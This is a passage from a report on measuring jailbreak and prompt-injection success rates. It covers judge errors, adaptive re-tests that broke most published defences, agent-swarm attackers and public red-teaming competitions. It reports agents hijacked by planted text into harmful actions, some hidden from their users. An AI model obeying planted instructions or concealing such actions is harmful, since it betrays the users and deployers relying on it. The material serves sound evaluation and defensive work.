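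Such differences occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work by Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose two judges often wrongly flagged a distinctive kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 but rarely made this mistake with other models. The same authors scored one attack with both a rule and a ChatGPT judge. The rule gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order of the two models.

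The direction of the error depends on the true rate, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show. The reported rate is too high when the true rate is below

$$\frac{\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FPR}+(1-\mathrm{TPR})}$$

and too low when it is above. Take a judge that catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The dividing line is then at 33%. A true ASR of 1% becomes a reported 5.9%, and a true ASR of 80% becomes a reported 73%. Well-protected models therefore tend to look worse than they are and poorly protected ones better, which makes the difference between them look smaller.

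A tester who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the distortion:

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

With the same judge, the correction changes a reported 10% to 5.9%. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The judge's error rates have to be estimated from responses that people have also labelled, and the number of labels needed can be large. Lee and colleagues consider a judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% that reports a rate of 30%. The corrected estimate is zero, but even with unlimited test data, it takes about 200 human labels to make the confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points. An interval that wide cannot distinguish a model that fails on 1% of requests from one that fails on 5%.

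*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor, because the denominator, TPR minus FPR, is then small. If the difference is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected one. Reusing one set of human labels for several models assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for all of them, but the Claude 2.1 example shows that they can differ.

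### How repeated attempts multiply false flags

The formula for repeated attempts also applies to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, the probability that it flags at least one of $K$ harmless responses to a request is $1-(1-f)^K$. A judge with $f = 0.5\%$ is 99.5% accurate on harmless responses, which most people would consider excellent, yet its errors would produce an ASR@100 of about 39% for a model that never gave a harmful response.

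Judge errors are probably not independent, and this matters as much as it does for successful attacks. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of responses to one request in ten, and none of the responses to the others, its average error rate is still 0.5%. But only a tenth of the requests can produce false flags, so the reported ASR@100 is about 10%, instead of the 39% that independent errors would produce. A tester therefore needs to check the judge's error rate for each request, or check the flagged responses directly.

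Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, did the latter on a large scale. They ran five kinds of attack, including plain requests, against four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests. People then labelled 6,642 responses that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 (22%) were harmful. The standard for harm was generous, since a response counted if the model had tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not work.

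Best-of-N, the random-variation attack that Hughes and colleagues introduced in 2024, had the highest uncorrected ASR in one of the comparisons by Schwinn and colleagues. It came last when they multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision (the share of flagged responses that are harmful). Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts, and the judge can wrongly flag a harmless response on any of them. Hughes and colleagues had removed false positives by hand, so this does not overturn their figures, but it casts doubt on later studies that relied on the judge alone.

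Multiplying by precision is right if the search stops at the first flagged response. But a real attacker can see that a response is useless and continue. If a request has five flagged responses, each with an independent 30% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 83%. Stopping at a false flag can therefore miss a later success, so the corrected ASR understates the danger from a persistent attacker. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses per request for this reason. Beyer and colleagues had done so, and in their check false positives often affected repeated sampling less than single greedy answers. Their corrected rates are also lower bounds, because they did not look for harmful responses that the judge had missed.

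Schwinn and colleagues also tested four other judges against the human labels and concluded that judges perform only slightly better than a coin flip on adversarial responses. This holds for their sample, but the sample contains only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged, so it leaves out the plain refusals that make up most of a normal test and that any judge should classify correctly. The finding is best read as applying to difficult cases, though an attack with thousands of attempts produces many of these. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because for some requests nearly all the judges agreed with each other and disagreed with the human labels.

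### One attack scored by three judges

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the choice of judge can change a result. They ran eight attacks on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 50 AdvBench requests, and scored the responses in three ways. The crudest is a keyword rule that counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second is the classifier from Huang and colleagues (2023). The third is a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which follows StrongREJECT's instructions to assess whether a response refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

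| Attack, averaged over three models | Keyword rule | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The translation attack ranks first of the eight under the keyword rule and the classifier, and last under Qwen3-30B. For one model, Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 responses that the selection procedure had picked as most harmful. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal and no help, so the keyword rule badly overstates the danger of this attack.

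In the fictional scenarios, the classifier may instead have missed successful attacks. It found none, while Qwen3-30B found 56 in 150 cases. If Qwen3-30B's verdicts are correct, a tester who used only the classifier would have wrongly called all three models safe against this attack. But nobody has checked those verdicts against independent human labels in this setting, and Qwen3-30B also wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack and guided another of the attacks. The results show that the judges disagree, and why they disagree on the translation attack, but they do not give a reliable true success rate for the other two attacks.

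Changing the number of attempts could also reverse a ranking. On the model Vicuna-7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% with up to 25 responses per request, while the fictional scenarios scored 32% with one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed both at most five responses, the rewriting attack scored 16% and the fictional scenarios scored 66%. The change also cut the rewriting attack's starting points from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

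Nguyen and colleagues then sent Llama 2 7B each of the 50 requests 100 times without any attack, at temperature 0.8. At one attempt per request, all three judges had reported an ASR of 0%. The results for 100 attempts were:

| How the responses were judged | ASR@100 |
|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 100% |
| Classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B | 50% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% |

The manual figure is only a rough check because it rests on one author's subjective judgement, but it suggests that the experiment contains two opposite errors. The one-shot test gave a result of 0% for a model that eventually produced harmful responses to about 21 of the 50 requests, which greatly understates the danger from a persistent attacker. The keyword rule gave more than twice the manual figure, partly because some responses were incoherent text containing words from the request.

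The experiment also casts doubt on the 83% that Chouldechova and colleagues obtained from plain requests, because they used the same 2023 classifier. If the classifier overcounted there as much as it did here, the true figure would be about 44%. This is only an indication because the requests differed, but a temperature of 2.0 tends to produce far more incoherent text than 0.8 does.

### Counting only consistent successes

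To remove lucky successes, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at the chip company Qualcomm, propose counting an attack prompt as successful only if all $k$ evaluations return a harmful verdict. They tested four attacks on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, as judges. In 11 combinations of attack, model and judge, raising $k$ from one to ten lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. For one attack, it fell from 96% to 80%. They conclude that published rates based on a single verdict are inflated.

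The drop disappears when the judge runs at temperature 0. Monteuuis and colleagues infer that it comes entirely from randomness in the judge's verdicts, so it does not measure how reliably the attacks work on the models. The judge's temperature can affect ASR more than $k$ does. With ten verdicts required, the ASR of one multi-turn attack was 86% at judge temperature 0 and 32% at 1.0. The paper's introduction says that a higher judge temperature inflates ASR, but in this result ASR fell at the higher temperature.

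Some of the drop may be real successes that the stricter rule discarded, rather than inflation. A judge that recognises a truly harmful response 95% of the time will return ten harmful verdicts in a row only 60% of the time, so requiring unanimity would discard 40% of the real successes. Without human labels, we can't tell how much of the 12 to 24 points comes from false flags and how much from discarded successes. The size of the experiment is also unclear, since the main text mentions ten prompts and an appendix gives 1,000. With ten prompts, one changed verdict moves a run's rate by ten points.

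Monteuuis and colleagues also apply the rule while searching for attack prompts, accepting a prompt only if it works $k$ times in a row. Raising $k$ from one to ten increased the final ASR, measured with ten verdicts, by 12 to 30 points. Consistency is useful here because an attacker whose account will be closed after a few refusals needs a prompt that works the first time. A researcher comparing two attacks wants to know which one produces reliable prompts, and a developer checking whether a repair worked needs prompts that reliably succeeded before it.

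The rule is a poor measure of a model's safety because one refusal in ten attempts is enough to record a request as safe. This is best-case reporting, and it omits the rare failures that a persistent attacker would find. If a request succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed is $p^k$, which shrinks as $k$ grows, while the chance of at least one success rises. The consistent rate therefore falls towards the share of requests that succeed every time. In the earlier example of 100 requests, where two succeed half the time and eight succeed 1% of the time, ASR@10 is 2.8%, but the rate for ten successes out of ten is 0.002%.

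A tester can still reduce the judge's random errors by requiring agreement between repeated verdicts on the same response, rather than between repeated responses from the model. Suppose a judge wrongly flags each harmless response 1% of the time, at random. Requiring two harmful verdicts on the same response cuts this to 0.01%, and the chance of at least one false flag in 100 harmless responses falls from 63% to 1%. The tester can then count a request as broken if any one response to it receives two harmful verdicts. Repeated verdicts do not correct mistakes that the judge makes every time, such as treating a translated request as an answer, and only people reading the flagged responses are likely to catch those.

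## Re-tests of defences by attackers who adapt

Even a correctly calculated attack success rate (ASR) describes only the attacks tested. Researchers who propose a defence, meaning anything added to a model or product to stop attacks, often test it with a static attack set and publish a low ASR. When other researchers adapted their attacks to each of these defences, the ASR was no longer low for most of them.

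### Image classifiers

Defences also failed re-tests in earlier work on image classifiers. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences against such changes from one leading conference in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. All nine papers claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the defences completely and one partially, while keeping to each paper's own threat model. For the six, the classifier's accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9%.

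The seven broken defences scrambled the gradient, the mathematical signal that attack software follows to improve an image step by step, without removing the weakness behind it. Athalye and colleagues list warning signs, such as an attack with full access to the model doing worse than one without it, or larger changes to the image not making the attack more successful. A tester who sees either sign should check whether the attack is faulty before crediting the defence.

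Not every defence fails when re-tested, however. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacks generated during training, kept 47% accuracy under the new attacks, and the results did not contradict the original claims about it.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences published with an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen recent defences and broke them all, although almost all of the original papers had reported adaptive tests. Authors had often reused attacks that had broken earlier defences without adapting them to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, but no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences, and they concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. They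 chose the thirteen for variety, so the result doesn't estimate how often defences fail in general.

### Twelve defences for language models

Research on language models largely went back to static tests, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested twelve defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Some add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some put a detector in front of the model, and others run a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

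The threat model covered attackers with access to the model's weights, its output probabilities, or only its final text. Nasr and colleagues set no limit on computation, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken rather than how much computation that would take. For each defence, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. They checked the successes by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to fool the scoring software instead of the defence.

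Four of the defences were tested against an attacker model that learns by trial and error. Its attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds a protective prompt. They succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model, and StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions apart from data. Data Sentinel, which checks incoming text with a secret key, had been reported to miss almost no attacks. The attacker got past it every time and made the model do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

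Repeating requests without changing them had exposed far fewer failures in Circuit Breakers. Beyer and colleagues sent each request 1,000 times and got harmful answers to only 13% of the requests. The two studies used different judges and perhaps different versions of the model, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Nasr and colleagues tested the other eight defences on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent encounters planted instructions while doing a task for its user. One defence, MetaSecAlign, is a version of Meta's Llama trained to ignore such instructions. Its published ASR was 2%, and the adaptive attack raised this to 96%. The other seven can be added to any model. In the table, "fixed" is the share of scenarios in which AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded, and "adaptive" is the share in which an automated search succeeded at least once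 within 800 queries (ASR@800).

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
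| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so all seven defences and the undefended model would have got perfect scores on a static test. Adaptive attacks on the same eight set-ups succeeded 47% to 81% of the time, depending on the set-up.

The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is also large in the top row, where there is no defence, so a large gap mainly shows that the fixed attack is weak. A fairer measure of a defence is how far its adaptive rate falls below the undefended one. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, only PIGuard lowers the rate by more than about ten points, and with PIGuard the agent completes barely half as many ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues say that defences which only change the prompt offer no improvement over the undefended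 model. That fits three of their four models, but Spotlighting cut the adaptive rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. With 80 scenarios, a 28-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so a defence that a re-test breaks in most cases can still do some good.

### What knowledge of the defence adds

An adaptive attack is aimed at a particular defence and usually involves more searching than a static attack, and either difference could explain its success. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence on which matters. The paper tested eight defences on 100 cases, using agents built on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. The attacker had full access to the agent, the detectors and the prompts. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the tool the attacker wanted, so the results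 depend very little on a judge's opinion.

Zhan and colleagues found that adaptive attacks had a success rate above 50% for every combination of defence and agent they tested. For two of the defences, they also ran attacks that they had optimised against the undefended agent.

| Defence and agent | Optimised attack that ignores the defence | Attack optimised against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text, Vicuna | 24% | 76% |
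| Filter for improbable text, Llama | 22% | 61% |
| Rewording of incoming text, Vicuna | 53% | 79% |
| Rewording of incoming text, Llama | 8% | 54% |

Both columns involve a computer search, so effort alone doesn't explain the difference. In the bottom row, a tester who ran a well-known optimised attack without adapting it would have published the 8% figure and believed the test was demanding. Tramèr and colleagues found the same mistake in papers on image classifiers.

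The adaptive rates are also higher than the ASRs of the undefended agents (56% for Vicuna and 9% for Llama). The undefended figures come from unoptimised attacks, so the difference does not show that the defences made the agents less safe.

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the most successful static attack on each defence with the most successful of six adaptive attacks, using two newer small models. On Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B it rose by 11.5 percentage points, for an average rise of 15.8 points across the two models. Adaptive attacks had success rates of up to 50.0% against the defences with the lowest static rates, which included PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign.

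The gaps that He and colleagues found are much smaller than most of those that Nasr and colleagues found, but they may still be overestimates. To save computation, He and colleagues measured static rates on 420 cases but adaptive rates on a "vulnerable subset" of only 40. If those 40 cases are easier to attack in general, part of the rise comes from the selection. A rate of 50% on 40 cases also has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. In another respect the gaps are too small, because a real attacker could try all six adaptive attacks on each case instead of only the one that works best on average. The two studies together give no standard factor for converting a static rate into an adaptive one.

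### Success as the attacker's budget and skill grow

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, shows how much the result depends on who attacks and for how long. The attacker is a group of 16 AI agents that share notes and may make 320 queries in total. In each of 100 invented scenarios, it tries to get another agent to make one particular tool call unrelated to the user's task. The table gives the share of scenarios in which every attempt failed.

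| Model under attack | Attacker Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 queries | Attacker Gemini 4 Argon, 150 queries | Attacker Gemini 4 Argon, up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

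Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, is the most robust of the seven. Its ASR@150 is zero when the attacker is Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the attacker is Gemini 4 Argon itself, the ASR@150 is 13% and the ASR at the full budget is 34%. An adaptive test can therefore go out of date as quickly as a static one, because its result depends on the best attacker available at the time.

The rise from 13% to 34% is also faster than repeated guessing could easily produce. If every query came from the same fixed process, the share of scenarios surviving 320 queries would be lowest when all of them were equally hard, and it would then be

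$$0.87^{320/150}\approx 74\%.$$

The observed share was 66%. With only 100 scenarios, chance could account for much of the difference. But for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, the shares that survived (6% and 10%) were also at or below the corresponding minimums (8% and 10%), and real scenarios are never equally hard. The later queries were therefore probably better than the earlier ones. If so, a forecast that assumed a fixed process and used only the first 150 queries would have been too optimistic about all three models.

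Attackers can also learn from one scenario to the next. Kurakin and colleagues used Gemini 4 Argon to attack Gemini 3.8 Flash, which resisted in 35% of scenarios when the attacker had no stored strategies. When the attacker could store what had worked in earlier scenarios and reuse it in later ones, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 5%. A test that starts afresh for each scenario does not measure the effect of this learning.

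Like repeated sampling, an adaptive search can level off while weaknesses remain. In experiments by Nasr and colleagues, the automated search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. On 29 scenarios that they also gave to human red-teamers, the search broke 69% within 800 queries, but each scenario was broken by at least one person.

### Whether the attacker is realistic

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with unlimited computation and full knowledge of the defence, though a developer could object that no product faces such an attacker. They defend both assumptions as standard practice in computer security, where designers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows the system. They add that a defence should not count as secure if somebody can break it in a day on ordinary hardware.

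The objection has some merit for the four defences attacked with a specially trained model, since few criminals would train one to break a single product. It has much less merit for the AgentDojo results. In the scenarios where the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence. For Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 14, which one person could type in an afternoon. Attackers also did not always need to know how the defence worked. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search reached an attack success rate of 76% without that information and 95% with it.

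The re-tests' assumption about what the attacker can observe is more doubtful than their assumption about the attacker's budget. The search received the agent's response to each attempt and, in tests of detectors, the detector's confidence score. Somebody who plants text in a web page usually can't watch a stranger's agent read it, and doesn't know exactly what the stranger asked for. An attacker can partly get round this by buying the same product and practising on it, but an attack tuned to one task may fail on another. The re-tests measure success on the task the attacker practised on, so they probably overstate how well a single planted text would work against many unknown users.

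Kurakin and colleagues made two other choices that could make their rates higher than a real product's. They switched off the protections Google adds around its models, and they gave the attacker harmless goals, such as logging a health reading, which a model has less reason to refuse. They argue that harmless goals test whether a model ignores planted instructions at all, and that an attacker can build a harmful result out of harmless steps. This justifies the test, but its figures do not measure theft or damage.

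One smaller experiment left Google's protections on and used AgentDojo's malicious goals. With GLM-5.3 as the attacker and 25 queries per scenario, the group of agents broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in six of 80 scenarios, and a publicly available attack broke it in two. These rates are far below those in the main experiment, where almost every attack on the same model succeeded. The two experiments also used different attackers, query limits and goals, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the protections.

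### Defences with adaptive tests of their own

Some authors now run adaptive tests before they publish. In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use a second language model to find planted instructions and delete them before the agent reads the text. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the second model, this lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 55% to zero. They then ran an automated attack that improved itself against the defended agent, and kept its five best results. The ASR was 0.34% with PromptArmor and 37% without it.

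This is better evidence than a static test gives, but one result weakens it. When Shi and colleagues used an automated method to develop attacks against the undefended agent, the attacks succeeded on that agent 70% of the time. Attacks that the same method developed against PromptArmor succeeded on the undefended agent only 37% of the time. The search may have had so few successes to learn from that it got worse at attacking in general, which would resemble the lost signal in the image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues did not re-test PromptArmor, but they cite it as a defence whose developers tested it with a generic attack instead of one designed to break it. PromptArmor is unbroken in these studies, but they did not put it through the kind of test that broke the other defences.

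Earlier defences also give reason for caution. The Data Sentinel paper reported almost no missed attacks in adaptive tests, but Nasr and colleagues got past the defence every time. Even the fixed attacks in AgentDojo succeeded 39% of the time against Data Sentinel when Shi and colleagues used it as a comparison. The low rate on the paper's own benchmark did not carry over to AgentDojo.

He and colleagues tested their own defence, RETA, more broadly. RETA trains a model to check whether each action follows from the user's request, using varied attacks written by another model. Under six kinds of adaptive attack, its average ASR was 2.9% on one small model and 3.75% on the other, and no single attack reached 10%. Six different attacks are a harder test than one, but the same team designed the defence and ran the attacks. Also, in a test of 40 cases, even zero successful attacks is compatible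 with a true ASR of 7%.

Combining defences might help, since an attack has to pass all of them. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026), an independent developer, re-tested detectors from his own open-source project. An attack tailored to one detector cut its detections from 19 out of 20 to none. In a separate test, he tailored 20 inputs to evade another detector, and the full set of detectors still caught all 20. However, he had not adapted those inputs to the full set, so the result is weak evidence of how the set would perform against an attacker who knows about all the detectors. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined.

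### Comparing one defence with another

Results from a re-test tuned to one defence cannot be used to rank it against others. Nasr and colleagues give this caution about their own results, because they used different benchmarks, models and attacks for different defences. Their attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 71% of the time against PIGuard, but this does not show that PIGuard is the better defence.

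Zhan and colleagues tried each of their tailored attacks on all the defences, and in most cases an attack worked best against the defence it was built for. Using one fixed set of attacks for every defence can therefore skew a ranking, since attacks built for defence A would tend to favour defence B. A fairer comparison gives the attacker the same starting point and budget against each defence, and lets the attack adapt separately to each. The AgentDojo table and the comparison of seven models by Kurakin and colleagues both come close to this, so the large differences they report are informative. Even then, a ranking may hold only for the attacker used, because another attacker could be better at exploiting a different defence's weaknesses.

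### Limits built into the system

Nearly all the broken defences depend on a model recognising or resisting an attack. Another kind of defence limits what the agent can do after the model has been fooled. In "plan-then-execute" designs such as CaMeL, the agent decides which tools to use before it reads any untrusted text, so planted instructions cannot add an action to the plan.

Nasr and colleagues left out systems that keep an agent from acting on planted instructions even when the model would obey them, because their attack was guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The study by He and colleagues also left these systems out, and Athalye and colleagues had earlier excluded image defences that came with mathematical proofs. The finding that all twelve defences failed therefore applies only to the kinds of defence the researchers chose to attack, and is not evidence against the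 systems they left out.

This protection makes the agent less useful. Shi and colleagues tested Tool Filter, a simple design of this kind that gives the agent only the tools it expects to need. It held the ASR to 0.79%, but the agent completed only 19% of its users' tasks under attack, compared with 64% without a defence. Many useful tasks, such as dealing with whatever is in an inbox, require the agent to decide what to do after reading something, so a plan made in advance can't cover them. Text from an attacker may also still affect what the agent writes or which values it passes to a permitted tool. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing these designs on scenarios where the agent's next step depends on what it reads.

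## Public attack competitions and government tests

In most of the re-tests, a small team of researchers chose the attacks. Public competitions let hundreds of outsiders choose them and pay for results, and governments have begun to run their own attack exercises. Both bring in ideas that a developer may not have had. Their headline figures are easy to misread, though, because the success rate per attempt depends on who took part and how many failed attacks they tried.

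### One competition with two headline results

Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI, ran a three-week prompt injection competition in late 2025 and published the results in March 2026. Entrants hid their attacks in e-mails, web pages and code repositories. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and hid it from the user. The competition had 464 participants, 13 models, 41 scenarios and $40,000 in prizes (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). Accounts differ on the number of attempts, but the organisers' current total is about 272,000. Of these, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

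Attackers broke every model at least once, yet the success rate per attempt ran from only 0.5% to 8.5%. The models at the two ends show how both can be true. (The scenario counts leave out four from a pilot round.)

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | about 12,000 | about 19,600 |
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Attempts that led to the harmful action, hidden or not | about 2% | about 16% |
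| Scenarios broken at least once | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Broken at all | Yes | Yes |

At a success rate of 0.5%, 12,000 attempts produce about 60 successes. A model twenty times as robust, with a rate of 0.025%, would still have a 95% chance of failing at least once in that many independent attempts. The fact that every model was broken shows that none of them is immune, so a deployer should not rely on the model alone where one hijacking would be a disaster. Models can be compared by their attack success rates per attempt, since the same crowd attacked all 13, but not by whether they were ever broken, since all of them were.

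The share of scenarios broken falls between the two and is probably the most useful of the three to a deployer with a particular task in mind. Opus 4.5 faced an average of about 324 attempts per scenario. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, attackers should have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they broke only 13. Either the model's weaknesses or the attackers' efforts were concentrated in certain scenarios. The 24 unbroken scenarios may still be vulnerable. By the rule of three, no successes in 324 attempts is compatible with a success rate as high as 0.9%, which is above the model's overall rate.

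The published rates are also lower because they count only attacks in which the agent hid the harmful action. If an agent has deleted a company's files, telling the company only partly reduces the harm. The rate of harmful actions, hidden or not, was about four times the published rate for Opus 4.5 and about twice the published rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Finding an attack and using it again

Dziemian argues that a 0.5% attack success rate is a serious risk because a deployed agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But the rate applies only to attacks, and very few of those inputs are attacks. If an agent reads 5,000 items a day and one of them is an attack of average quality, we would expect about one success every 200 days.

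However, assuming that attacks are of average quality can understate the danger. Most of the failed attempts came from people still looking for an attack that worked, and an attacker who has found one can send the same text again. When the organisers re-ran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally broken, at least half worked again. For Opus 4.5, a proven attack was therefore roughly a hundred times as likely to succeed as an average attempt in the competition. The organisers call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to a single message, because entrants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. The access they gave attackers supports that description, but the rates also count the failed attempts, so a proven attack can succeed more often than they suggest.

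An attack that works on one model may work on others. The organisers re-ran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the others, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. A test that takes its attacks from weaker models will therefore make a strong model look safer than it is.

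In an earlier competition, selected attacks also succeeded far more often than the average attempt. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, a rate of 3.4%. Nearly all the agents broke most of the tested rules within 10 to 100 queries. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues) reports that a set of attacks drawn from the successes worked almost 100% of the time.

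### The US tests of agent hijacking

In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured the effects of repeating attacks and of improving them. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models in the AgentDojo benchmark. The model is long out of date, but the test design is still instructive.

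For the first measurement, CAISI used five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless e-mail to a stranger to stealing a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. The 20% of attacks that failed all 25 times must have been much harder than average, and each attempt probably had less than about an 11% chance of success. The average also combines tasks that would do very different kinds of harm. CAISI notes that downloading and running a malicious program had a high success rate and would be highly damaging, while stealing files succeeded less often but could still do great harm.

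CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks aimed at this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the tasks in one AgentDojo environment, a simulated office, and tested them on the rest. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in three other environments.

One objection to the adaptive re-tests is that they mostly measured success on the task the attacker had practised on. Testing on held-out tasks partly answers this, because the attack still worked four times in five when the attackers had never seen the user's task. However, the attackers knew the model and had practised in similar environments, so the result does not cover an attacker who knows nothing about the target. The increases of 23 and 70 points cannot be compared exactly because they come from different sets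 of tasks.

CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has kept publishing. NIST, its parent agency, lists an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro from April 2026, and CAISSI lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026. The centre also helped analyse the Gray Swan competition. Its post *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such competitions because human attackers keep adapting after models have learned to resist known attacks. The post adds that DeepSeek models were easier to hijack than leading US models in an earlier evaluation.

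One lesson from 2025 was to run each attack more than once, but the competition's organisers ran each only once per model because of the volume of attacks. They acknowledge that one run may be unreliable.

### What counts as an attempt

A success rate per attempt also depends on what the tester counts as an attempt. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used automated attackers to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests. Franco counted a response as harmful if at least four of five judge models agreed that it was, then divided the number of harmful responses by the total number of attempts.

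| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching search that learns from replies | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Rewriting in a loop (only some of the requests) | 7.7% | 4.7% | not run |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

In the top row, an "attempt" is a search of up to three rounds with several prompts in each, so 8.5% is the share of requests for which a short search succeeded. In the bottom row, an attempt is a single fixed prompt, and every request received six of them. Pooling all four rows would give Opus 4.8 a rate of 2.0%, because fixed templates make up 70% of the attempts and hardly ever succeed. Adding more ineffective templates would lower the rate further, as happens in a competition when entrants submit many weak attacks.

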